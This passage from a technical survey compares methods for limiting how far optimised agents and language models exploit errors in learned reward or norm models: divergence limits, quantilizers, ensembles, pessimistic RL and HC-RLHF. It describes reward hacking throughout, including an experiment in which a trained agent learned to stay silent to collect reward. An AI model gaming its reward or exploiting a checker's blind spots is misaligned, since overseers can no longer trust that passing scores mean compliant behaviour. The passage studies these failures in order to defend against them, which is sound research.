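A chi-squared limit restricts the average squared change in probability. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy restricted to the permitted set, and let $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the factor by which the optimised policy $\pi$ changes the probability of output $y$. Wachi and colleagues use the *coverage coefficient*

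$$C=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[w^2]=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

which equals 1 when nothing has changed. If violations have share $\kappa$ under $\pi_0$ and share $p$ under $\pi$, they prove that

$$|p-\kappa|\le\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)} .$$

The cap holds because $p-\kappa$ is the covariance, under $\pi_0$, of the factor $w$ and a variable that equals 1 for violations and 0 otherwise. A covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, and the two variances here are $C-1$ and $\kappa(1-\kappa)$. With $\kappa=0.01$ and $C=2$, the cap on $p$ is $0.01+\sqrt{0.0099}\approx 0.11$.

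Language-model training normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

in units called nats. The cheapest way to raise the share of violations from $\kappa$ to $p$ is to multiply all of them by one factor and all acceptable outputs by another, which costs

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\kappa}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa=0.01$ and $p=0.5$ this comes to $1.96-0.34\approx 1.61$ nats, so a budget of that size allows violations to make up half of what the agent does.

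Early stopping ends training after a set number of steps, but the distance the agent moves in that time depends on how much violations earn. In the simplified model of the previous section, an agent with strength $k=1$ that starts at 1% violations reaches 17% if a violation earns 3 extra points, but 99.6% if it earns 10. Designers can measure the distance during training and stop at a chosen value, but then they are using a KL or chi-squared limit.

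The table repeats the calculation for rarer violations. The last column gives the largest possible gain in average task reward, in standard deviations, if the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution.

| Limit | Cap from 1% | Cap from 0.1% | Cap from 0.01% | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.75 |
| Chi-squared, $C=2$ | 11% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.94 |
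| KL, 1.61 nats | 50% | 32% | 23% | 1.8 |
| Early stopping | none | none | none | no fixed limit |

The KL budget in the table is looser than the other two limits, so comparing only the first column would be unfair. A budget of 0.17 nats also gives a cap of 11%, but it allows a gain of only about 0.6 standard deviations. The other columns show a more fundamental difference in how the caps respond to a better norm model. When the norm model makes a hundredth as many errors, the quantilizer's cap falls by a factor of 100, the chi-squared cap by about 11 and the KL cap by about 2. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the change in probability, so the agent can make rare behaviour much more likely with only a small increase in divergence.

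### Penalties in place of budgets

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward instead of enforcing a budget. With a KL penalty they maximise $\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution,

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

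This is the previous section's simplified model with $k=1/\beta$, so violations can rise abruptly, as they do there, even when the KL penalty works exactly as designed.

With the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C-1)$, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows only linearly with its reward:

$$w(y)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\eta}{\beta}\Big),$$

where the number $\eta$ makes the factors average 1. For a robot that starts with 1% garden crossings, each worth 3 points more than the pavement, the two penalties lead to these shares of crossings:

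| Price $\beta$ | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4.0% |
| 1/2 | 80% | 6.9% |
| 1/3 | 99% | 9.9% |

Using the same $\beta$ for both is reasonable because, for small changes, the KL divergence is about half of $C-1$ and the two penalties are nearly equal. They differ more for larger changes. The chi-squared penalty doesn't protect the garden at every $\beta$. At $\beta=0.03$, the robot still crosses it on every delivery.

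### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues use the linear rule to build a replacement for Best-of-N called *constrained pessimistic sampling*. "Pessimistic" means cautious about high learned rewards, not about uncertain norm judgements. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw $N$ candidates and discard those that the norm model rejects.
2. Clip the learned rewards to a fixed range, so that an absurdly high score counts no more than the top of the range.
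3. Find the $\eta$ for which the factors $\max(0,(r-\eta)/\beta)$ average 1 over the $m$ candidates that remain, with $r$ now the clipped reward.
4. Pick one of these candidates at random, each with a probability equal to its factor divided by $m$.

Suppose that 100 candidates pass the norm model, of which 99 are acceptable with a learned reward of 1 and one is a violation with a learned reward of 6. Best-of-N would always return the violation. With a clipping range from 0 to 4 and $\beta=1$, the violation's reward drops to 4, the average reward is 1.03, and $\eta$ is 0.03. Each acceptable candidate then has a factor of 0.97 and the violation has a factor of 3.97, so the procedure returns the violation about 4% of the time.

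The clipping gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on $N$. If the range has width $R$, the coverage coefficient $C$ is at most $1+R/\beta$, so setting $\beta=R$ guarantees $C\le 2$. With $R=4$ and $\beta=1$, the theorem caps violations at 21% in the example that starts from 1%. The proof also shows that no output becomes more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely. This stronger bound lowers the cap to 5%, the same as for a quantilizer with $q=0.2$.

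Designers who lack labelled samples from the permitted set can bound the starting share $\kappa$ from the norm model's average error. Wachi and colleagues show that

$$\kappa\le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^2 h},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the safety score, $b$ is the passing mark and $h$ is the share of outputs that pass. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $b=0.8$ and $h=0.4$, the bound is about 1%. People must still supply the true labels from which to compute $\varepsilon$, and the bound holds only for the reference policy that produced those outputs.

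Earlier work on search without a norm model had already pointed towards such limits. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct cases where Best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least

$$c\cdot\min\big\{1,\sqrt{N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}\big\},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's error and $c$ is a constant. With an error of 0.01, this guaranteed loss is ten times as large at $N=10{,}000$ as at $N=100$. They also propose pessimistic alternatives. As Wachi and colleagues describe them, under suitable conditions these alternatives don't deteriorate as $N$ grows, but they can't tell which outputs a norm model has wrongly accepted.

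### Heavy-tailed rewards

Clipping matters because a KL limit alone can fail to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high learned reward, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, and no more true utility than the reference policy.

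For example, suppose the learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. An agent that produces outputs with rewards above $t=1{,}000$ 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can get the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats by producing more extreme outputs less often, with rewards above $t=1{,}000{,}000$ once in 100,000 times.

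Chi-squared divergence reverses this. The same two policies have coverage coefficients of about 100,000 and 100 million, so any realistic limit excludes both. This advantage disappears if the tail is so heavy that the reward has infinite variance. With a tail probability of $t^{-1.5}$ instead of $t^{-3}$, the chi-squared divergence also shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

The KL caps in the earlier table still hold under the theorem, because a policy with almost no divergence commits almost exactly as many violations as the reference policy. But a few of its outputs produce all the gain in learned reward, and if higher learned reward goes with worse violations, the average harm can still grow without limit. A KL penalty, unlike a KL budget, also gives no cap in this case, because an unbounded reward can outweigh the penalty at any fixed coefficient $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely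 that both the reward and the divergence would grow without limit than that the divergence would shrink to zero.

Two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, were tested for heavy-tailed rewards. Their scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model, but results on 30,000 random token sequences were less clear for the larger model. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found none that would help much. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This makes the catastrophic case seem unlikely for those models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences.

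Light tails guarantee good results only if the error is independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. They also warn that clipping has a drawback, since a trading program with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

### A reference policy learned by imitation

All the calculations so far take the reference policy as given. In practice, it is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL limits to such a model constrain the agent very little in unfamiliar situations.

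KL divergence isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose that a person never crosses gardens and an imitator, for lack of evidence, gives garden crossings a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes crosses gardens.

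An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable account of the person it imitates and gives more weight to simpler ones. One account is that the person behaves as recorded until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. No recording contradicts this account. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary account, it keeps about a millionth of the ordinary account's weight. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore needs a budget of only about 14 nats. More recordings help extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

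The proof concerns an idealised system that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

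The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, so the agent could reliably earn reward if both sides stayed silent. The first few silences used most of the agent's budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

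The experiment has only three usable runs for each budget, and silence is rude rather than dangerous. Silence is also a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to reward, so the result doesn't confirm the theory's claim that reward-maximising policies are simple. But it does show how far a policy can change within a budget of 10 nats. Any behaviour that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy can become certain. A quantilizer that samples whole conversations from the top tenth would cap the same behaviour at 0.05%, and a chi-squared limit with $C=2$ would cap it at 0.7%.

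Cohen and colleagues instead propose a different imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to crossing gardens, so does the imitator, and no finite KL budget allows the agent to cross them. With high probability, the true model of the person is among those kept, in which case a budget relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same budget relative to the person. Requests for help also become rare over time. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this imitator. A handful of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where catastrophe is possible.

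### Agents that act many times

With its smaller budget, the Mixtral agent kept its divergence to an average of 0.04 nats per token. A robot's average divergence can also be small when its behaviour changes a lot. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps and passes one garden gate, which the reference policy enters 1% of the time. An agent that enters it half the time but otherwise matches the reference policy diverges by 1.61 nats at that step, an average of 0.016 nats per step over the whole delivery.

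Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore use chi-squared divergence to compare *occupancy measures*, which record how much time a policy spends in each state and with each action. In these terms, the robot now spends 50 times as long in the garden. Their theory assumes only that the learned reward and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the reference policy's behaviour.

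The guarantee follows from the same argument as the cap on violations. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Then the learned reward is $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. A policy at chi-squared distance $\chi^2$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac{\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

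With $\rho=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, any gain in learned reward above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a gain in true reward. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses the same framework and gives the required penalty strength as $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the learned reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model. They estimated the divergence with a network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Limits on occupancy measures gave higher true reward than limits on action probabilities in all of these environments, and chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the choice of penalty strength. The experiments measured true reward, not norm violations. One can apply the inequality to a norm model by taking $r-\lambda\hat c$ as the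 learned reward and $r-\lambda c$ as the true one, but the guarantee then covers only the total reward, so a large gain on the task can offset additional violations.

Repeated choices are a problem for quantilizers too. If a robot samples from the top tenth at each of two steps, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, and over ten steps the factor can reach ten billion. The share of single steps that break a norm can still rise at most tenfold, but this cap doesn't cover violations made up of many individually harmless steps, such as passing the same person's window every hour. Sampling whole plans restores the cap, but good plans may be so rare in the reference policy that sampling never finds them.

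### Objections and replies

A limit doesn't remove the violations that the reference policy already commits. At $C=1$ their share is exactly $\kappa$, so a robot that makes 1,000 deliveries a day with a $\kappa$ of 1% crosses ten gardens a day. Wachi and colleagues accept that their method limits amplification but can't remove contamination. The method isn't always safer than Best-of-N, because acceptable outputs sometimes have the heavier reward tail. A defender can reply that the designer seldom knows in advance which tail is heavier, and that the limit keeps the damage near a level that people can measure beforehand. The limit also keeps the probability of anything the reference policy never does at zero. A limit on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, doesn't guarantee this. Cohen and colleagues show that it lets an agent put new probability on exactly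 the actions with the highest expected reward.

Critics also point out that the limit holds back good behaviour along with bad. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 candidates is typically 3.2 standard deviations above average, while a random choice from the top tenth averages 1.75 above. Cohen and colleagues concede that their proposal achieves decent performance without catastrophe, rather than the best possible performance. Whether this sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the hidden costs. *When to use quantilization* assumes that the reference policy has an average hidden cost of at most $k$. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ is then guaranteed at least its average visible reward minus $k/q$. If $k$ is 0.1 standard deviations, the guaranteed gain is 0.9 for the top fifth and 0.76 for the top tenth, but $-7.3$ for the top hundredth. If hidden losses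 have a known maximum, either plain optimisation or pure imitation can give the better guarantee, depending on that maximum and on $k$. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

The most serious difficulty is that the approach needs a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. A language model trained on human text may be good enough for many purposes. A robot that learns from scratch begins with random movements, and staying close to those is neither safe nor useful. Its designers can record people making deliveries and train an imitator, but they then face the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Sampling from the top tenth of such a distribution can make rare disasters ten times as likely, which may be too much risk.

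## Second view: treat uncertain norm judgements as violations

The second view assumes that most of the norm model's mistakes occur in situations where it had little data. If the agent is penalised for uncertainty as it would be for a violation, it has no reason to enter those situations. This approach doesn't need a reference policy that already behaves well.

This uncertainty comes from missing data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it *epistemic* and says it arises when a model has to predict the cost of states and actions outside its training distribution. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes instead from randomness in the world, such as whether a pedestrian will step left or right, so more street scenes won't remove it. A few labelled garden crossings, however, would resolve the model's uncertainty about the garden.

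The best argument for this view is that profitable violations often lie where data are missing, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions covers many of the violations a strongly rewarded agent would exploit, even if the designer doesn't know what the norm model's errors are. The penalty also leaves the agent free to change its behaviour wherever the norm model has plenty of data, whereas a limit on policy change restrains it everywhere. In Wachi and colleagues' terms, pessimism about norms reduces contamination of the permitted set, and a limit on optimisation reduces the amplification that follows.

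### Three ways to charge for uncertainty

The usual way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, which is several copies of the norm model with different random starting values or different samples of the labels. Where data are plentiful, the copies should agree. Where data are scarce, each copy extrapolates in its own way, and their estimates $\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_M$ should spread out. The **pessimistic cost** adds $k$ standard deviations to the mean:

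$$\hat c^{+}(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+k\,\sigma(s,a),\qquad \mu=\frac1M\sum_i\hat c_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_i(\hat c_i-\mu)^2}.$$

The **worst-member rule** takes the highest estimate, $\max_i \hat c_i(s,a)$. A **distance penalty** needs only one norm model and adds a charge for being far from the training data,

$$\hat c(s,a)+\rho\,\mathrm{dist}\big((s,a),\mathcal D\big),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training set and $\rho$ is the price of distance. Any of the three can replace $\hat c$ in a weighted sum, a constraint or a filter.

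Take five norm models, $k=2$ and a filter that accepts anything up to 0.5:

| Estimates from the five models | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic cost | Worst member | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.60, 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.60 | block |
| 0.05, 0.06, 0.05, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.058 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.07 | accept |

The mean alone would allow the first act, but one dissenting model is enough to block it. The second act is a violation, but all five models make the same mistake about it, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

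The two ensemble rules give the same answer in the first row because, with five models and $k=2$, the pessimistic cost equals the highest estimate when the other four are equal. In larger ensembles, the rules can give different answers. If nineteen models gave 0.075 and one gave 0.60, the pessimistic cost would be 0.33 and the act would pass, but the worst-member rule would still block it.

Pessimism also helps with the weighted sum. In the delivery example, the garden had an estimate of 0.05 and the pavement 0.02, so $\lambda$ had to exceed 100 before the pavement scored higher. Suppose the garden's 0.05 is the average of five models, four that give 0 and one that gives 0.25. Its pessimistic estimate is then 0.25. If the estimate for the familiar pavement rises only to 0.04, a $\lambda$ of 15 is enough.

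An ensemble protects less against search when its members share more errors. With 100 garden routes and a 2% error rate, the robot had an 87% chance of finding a route that a single norm model wrongly accepted. If five models made independent errors, all five would accept a given violation about three times in a billion. If half of each model's errors were common to all five, the robot would still have a 63% chance of finding a route that all five wrongly accepted. Models trained on the same labels will share some errors, since a wrong label or missing context affects all of them. An agent that searches hard against the pessimistic cost will also end up with violations that all the models accept, because the cost penalizes the others.

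### Inverse reward design

An ensemble's uncertainty comes from whatever disagreement training happens to produce. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead derives uncertainty from the conditions under which the designer worked. In its example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into it.

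The method treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants:

1. Alice chooses weights $\tilde w$ for features of the terrain, and these weights produce some behaviour in her training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of that behaviour, such as the number of grass squares crossed.
2. The robot considers many candidates $w$ for the weights she really has in mind. It assumes that she would probably choose $\tilde w$ if the resulting behaviour is good by the standard of $w$, so that $P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto \exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)$. The number $\beta$ expresses how good she is at designing rewards.
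3. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate.
4. The robot samples a set of candidates and picks the route with the best worst case,

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top\phi(s_t),$$

where $\xi$ is a route and $\phi(s_t)$ are the features of the square it reaches at step $t$.

The training map has no lava, so candidates that differ only in their weight on lava predict Alice's choice equally well. That weight stays as uncertain as it was at the start, and the worst case in the sample is bad. Step 4 has to use the worst case because maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights. If the candidates' positive and negative weights on lava cancel out, the average is zero and the robot drives through the lava.

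The zero point of a reward is arbitrary, but in worst-case planning, adding a constant to the features can change which route has the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference, and the average feature counts from training worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled reward function then has to give a low reward to only one type of terrain at a time.

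They tested the method on small grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it mostly avoided lava, and it also avoided squares that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square instead of terrain labels, and it did nearly as well if Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers.

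Results were clearly worse when her reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and target. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as target, and the robot then had to plan from those labels. This version is the closest to a norm model, which also reduces an unfamiliar situation to a familiar category before the agent plans. After that reduction, little of the original uncertainty may remain for the method to recover.

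Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list two further limits. A robot that avoids everything new also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no linear reward would express what Alice wants, so weighing the candidates carefully would not help.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

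Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings. An ordinary agent tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated from the recordings, and it never discovers the mistake because it can't try the actions during training. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) analyses a remedy that subtracts an *uncertainty quantifier*, $\Gamma(s,a)$, from each estimated value. With probability at least $1-\xi$, for some small $\xi$, the quantifier must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action at once. Subtracting it reverses the sign of the bonus that exploration methods add to attract an agent to unfamiliar actions.

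*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the resulting guarantee. With $\gamma$ as the discount factor and $\pi^*$ as the best policy, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}2\gamma^t\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The expectation is over what the *best* policy would do, so recordings of good behaviour are enough, and gaps in the data about actions the agent shouldn't take don't make it perform worse. This is useful for a norm model because recordings of compliant deliveries are easy to get.

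For norms, the quantifier $\Gamma$ is added to the estimated cost. If $c\le\hat c+\Gamma$ holds for every action and the filter accepts only actions with $\hat c+\Gamma\le 0.5$, then no violation with a true cost of 1 can pass. The hard part is finding such a $\Gamma$. The second act in the table above has a true cost of 1 and a mean estimate of 0.058, so $\Gamma$ would have to be at least 0.94, but the ensemble's value was 0.015.

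*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the worst member of an ensemble is only a proxy for a confidence bound. Ensembles often mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, so members may disagree because the outcome is random rather than because data are missing. The paper adds that epistemic uncertainty can persist in large datasets if the policy that collected them was biased. For example, a million recordings of couriers who keep to the pavement contain no data about crossing gardens.

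### Conservative safety critics

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies offline pessimism to an agent that is still learning by trial and error. A *safety critic* $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ eventually leads to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Training fits this estimate to the failures the agent has observed, while also raising it for actions the current policy favours and lowering it for actions already in the records.

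The size of the resulting overestimate follows from the training objective. If the critic could store a separate value for each state and action, each update would set

$$Q_C(s,a)=\text{fitted estimate}+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_D$ is how often the action occurs in the records for that state and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the pessimism. With $\alpha=0.1$, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up 5% of the records has an estimate 0.9 too high. Actions that the policy has abandoned can have estimates that are slightly too low. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the excess is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence between policy and records, so this form of pessimism works much like a penalty on moving away from the data.

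Before acting, the agent draws actions from its policy and rejects any for which the critic's estimate, $Q_C$, exceeds a threshold. If no draw passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold falls when the previous round of training had more failures. Policy updates also use the critic, constraining the average of $Q_C$ with a Lagrange multiplier, and a KL limit keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

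Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure in an episode stays below

$$\chi+\zeta-H\Delta+H^2\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

Here $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, $\chi$ is the failure rate that the designer allows, $\zeta$ is sampling error, $\Delta$ is the average overestimate, $\delta$ is the KL limit, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk at any one state. The overestimate tightens the bound, but the last term can be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$ it equals $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee unless $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the overestimate is considerable.

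The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. In simulated tasks that included mazes with traps, a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, at similar task reward. One comparison method, which used an ensemble of critics, also came close to zero failures in the end, but the conservative critic did so much earlier. Failures still occurred when the allowed rate was set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate at the start of training.

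All of this relies on a true failure signal. The environment signals when the robot has fallen, so the critic only has to be pessimistic about which actions lead to a fall. If a norm model supplied the signal instead, it would return zero, meaning no violation, for a garden crossing. The critic would overestimate the risk of the first few crossings, but each crossing it allowed would add another record labelled harmless. Once garden crossings made up 40% of the records and half of the policy's actions, the overestimate would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.025.

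### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

A more ambitious proposal does without a list of norms. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers a countable set of models of the whole world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a share $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%.
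2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of the models it has kept.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of a human mentor at random from its beliefs. If following that mentor looks better than the worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also does so if the worst-case value of every policy is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. For an event $E$, take a world-model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ occurs and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until $E$ happens, no observation can count against this model, so its probability stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the model in its set, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The previous section described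 hypotheses of this form, which follow the record until some new event, as a danger for imitators, but here they protect people from the agent.

The probability that the agent itself never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, a guarantee of 99% requires $\beta=0.9999999$. A long period in which the mentor takes every action would help, because the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that requests for help become rare.

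The theorem has demanding conditions. The set of world-models must contain the true one, and it must be rich enough to include models that can detect $E$ within fixed limits on time and memory. Rewards must be bounded, and the true rewards must always be above zero. People must also be able to trust the mentor, since the guarantee allows the mentor to cause the event. No practical algorithm exists except for very simple sets of models.

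The guarantee is also limited for social norms because it covers only events *without precedent*. Nobody has to define garden crossing in advance for the guarantee to cover it. But if a mentor once took a shortcut through a garden and still earned reward afterwards, that observation rules out the protective world-model, and the agent may cross gardens whenever doing so increases its reward. The theorem is therefore more useful for preventing a first catastrophe than for preventing everyday rudeness, which has many precedents.

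### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, offer something closer to practice. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which limits the average output of a learned cost model, and adds a statistical guarantee. Training uses the constraint

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb S}[C]\le\tau,$$

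where $C$ is the cost model's score for a response, $\hat{\mathbb E}$ and $\hat{\mathbb S}$ are its mean and standard deviation over sampled responses, and $\tau$ is the limit. The factor $K(\delta)$ grows as the tolerated failure probability $\delta$ shrinks. After training comes a safety test on prompts held back for the purpose. The cost model scores the new language model's responses to $m$ such prompts, and the procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

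$$U=\bar C+\frac{\sigma(C)}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's distribution. If the bound is low enough, the procedure returns the language model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The theorem states that the procedure returns an unsafe model with probability at most $\delta$.

The constraint in HC-RLHF has the same form as $\mu+k\sigma$, but its standard deviation measures how much one cost model's scores vary across many responses, whereas $\sigma$ in an ensemble measures how much several norm models' scores differ for a single response. If the cost model makes the same confident mistake about all the responses, its scores vary little and the safety margin is small.

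The theorem also defines "unsafe" as an average learned cost above $\tau$. The proof needs the test scores to be unbiased estimates of the quantity it bounds, and they are, because that quantity is itself an average of the cost model's scores. Du and colleagues distinguish the unknown true cost $c^*$ from the model trained to estimate it, and with that distinction the average true cost splits into two parts:

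$$\mathbb E[c^*]=\mathbb E[C]+\mathbb E[c^*-C].$$

HC-RLHF bounds the first part. It puts no bound on the second, which contains every permitted violation.

For example, suppose that 4,000 test responses have an average learned cost of $-1$ and a standard deviation of 3. With $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound is $-0.94$, so the model passes with a limit of $\tau=0$. Suppose also that 5% of the responses are harmful in a way that the cost model misses, with a learned cost of $-1$ and a true cost of $+20$. The average true cost is then $+0.05$, which is over the limit. A hundred times as many test responses would shrink the margin for sampling error from 0.06 to 0.006 and make the certificate look stronger, but the gap between the average learned and true costs would still be 1.05.

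In their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues treat zero cost as the line between harmless and harmful, but their human labels don't determine where zero lies. They leave out the terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point and train only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to both costs doesn't change these comparisons. The printed algorithm also mistakenly compares the average cost with 0 even when $\tau$ is negative. Subtracting $\tau$ from each score would fix this.

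The main check of the guarantee found no failures in 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$. That is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, but the trials again used the learned cost to define failure. GPT-4o mini, a separate language model, compared how two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one trained with each method, responded to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. The stricter constraint therefore probably reduces harm somewhat, although the sample is small and a judge model can also differ from the true norm.

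*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which proposes a rival cost model, reports cases where Safe RLHF's cost model differs widely from expert judgement. That model reacts to certain words regardless of context, and because it learns from comparisons, it has to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost. These examples are mostly false alarms, but they show that the second term in the equation isn't negligible.

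The same statistical methods would work just as well with better labels. If people marked each of the 4,000 held-out responses as a violation or not, Hoeffding's inequality, which the HC-RLHF paper gives as an alternative to Student's test, would show with 90% confidence ($\delta=0.1$) that the true violation rate is at most 1.7 percentage points above the observed rate. With 400 labels, the margin would be 5.4 points. The bound would hold for that trained model only as long as users' prompts stay similar to the held-out ones, a condition Chittepu and colleagues also state for their bound.

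### Uncertainty about the norm itself

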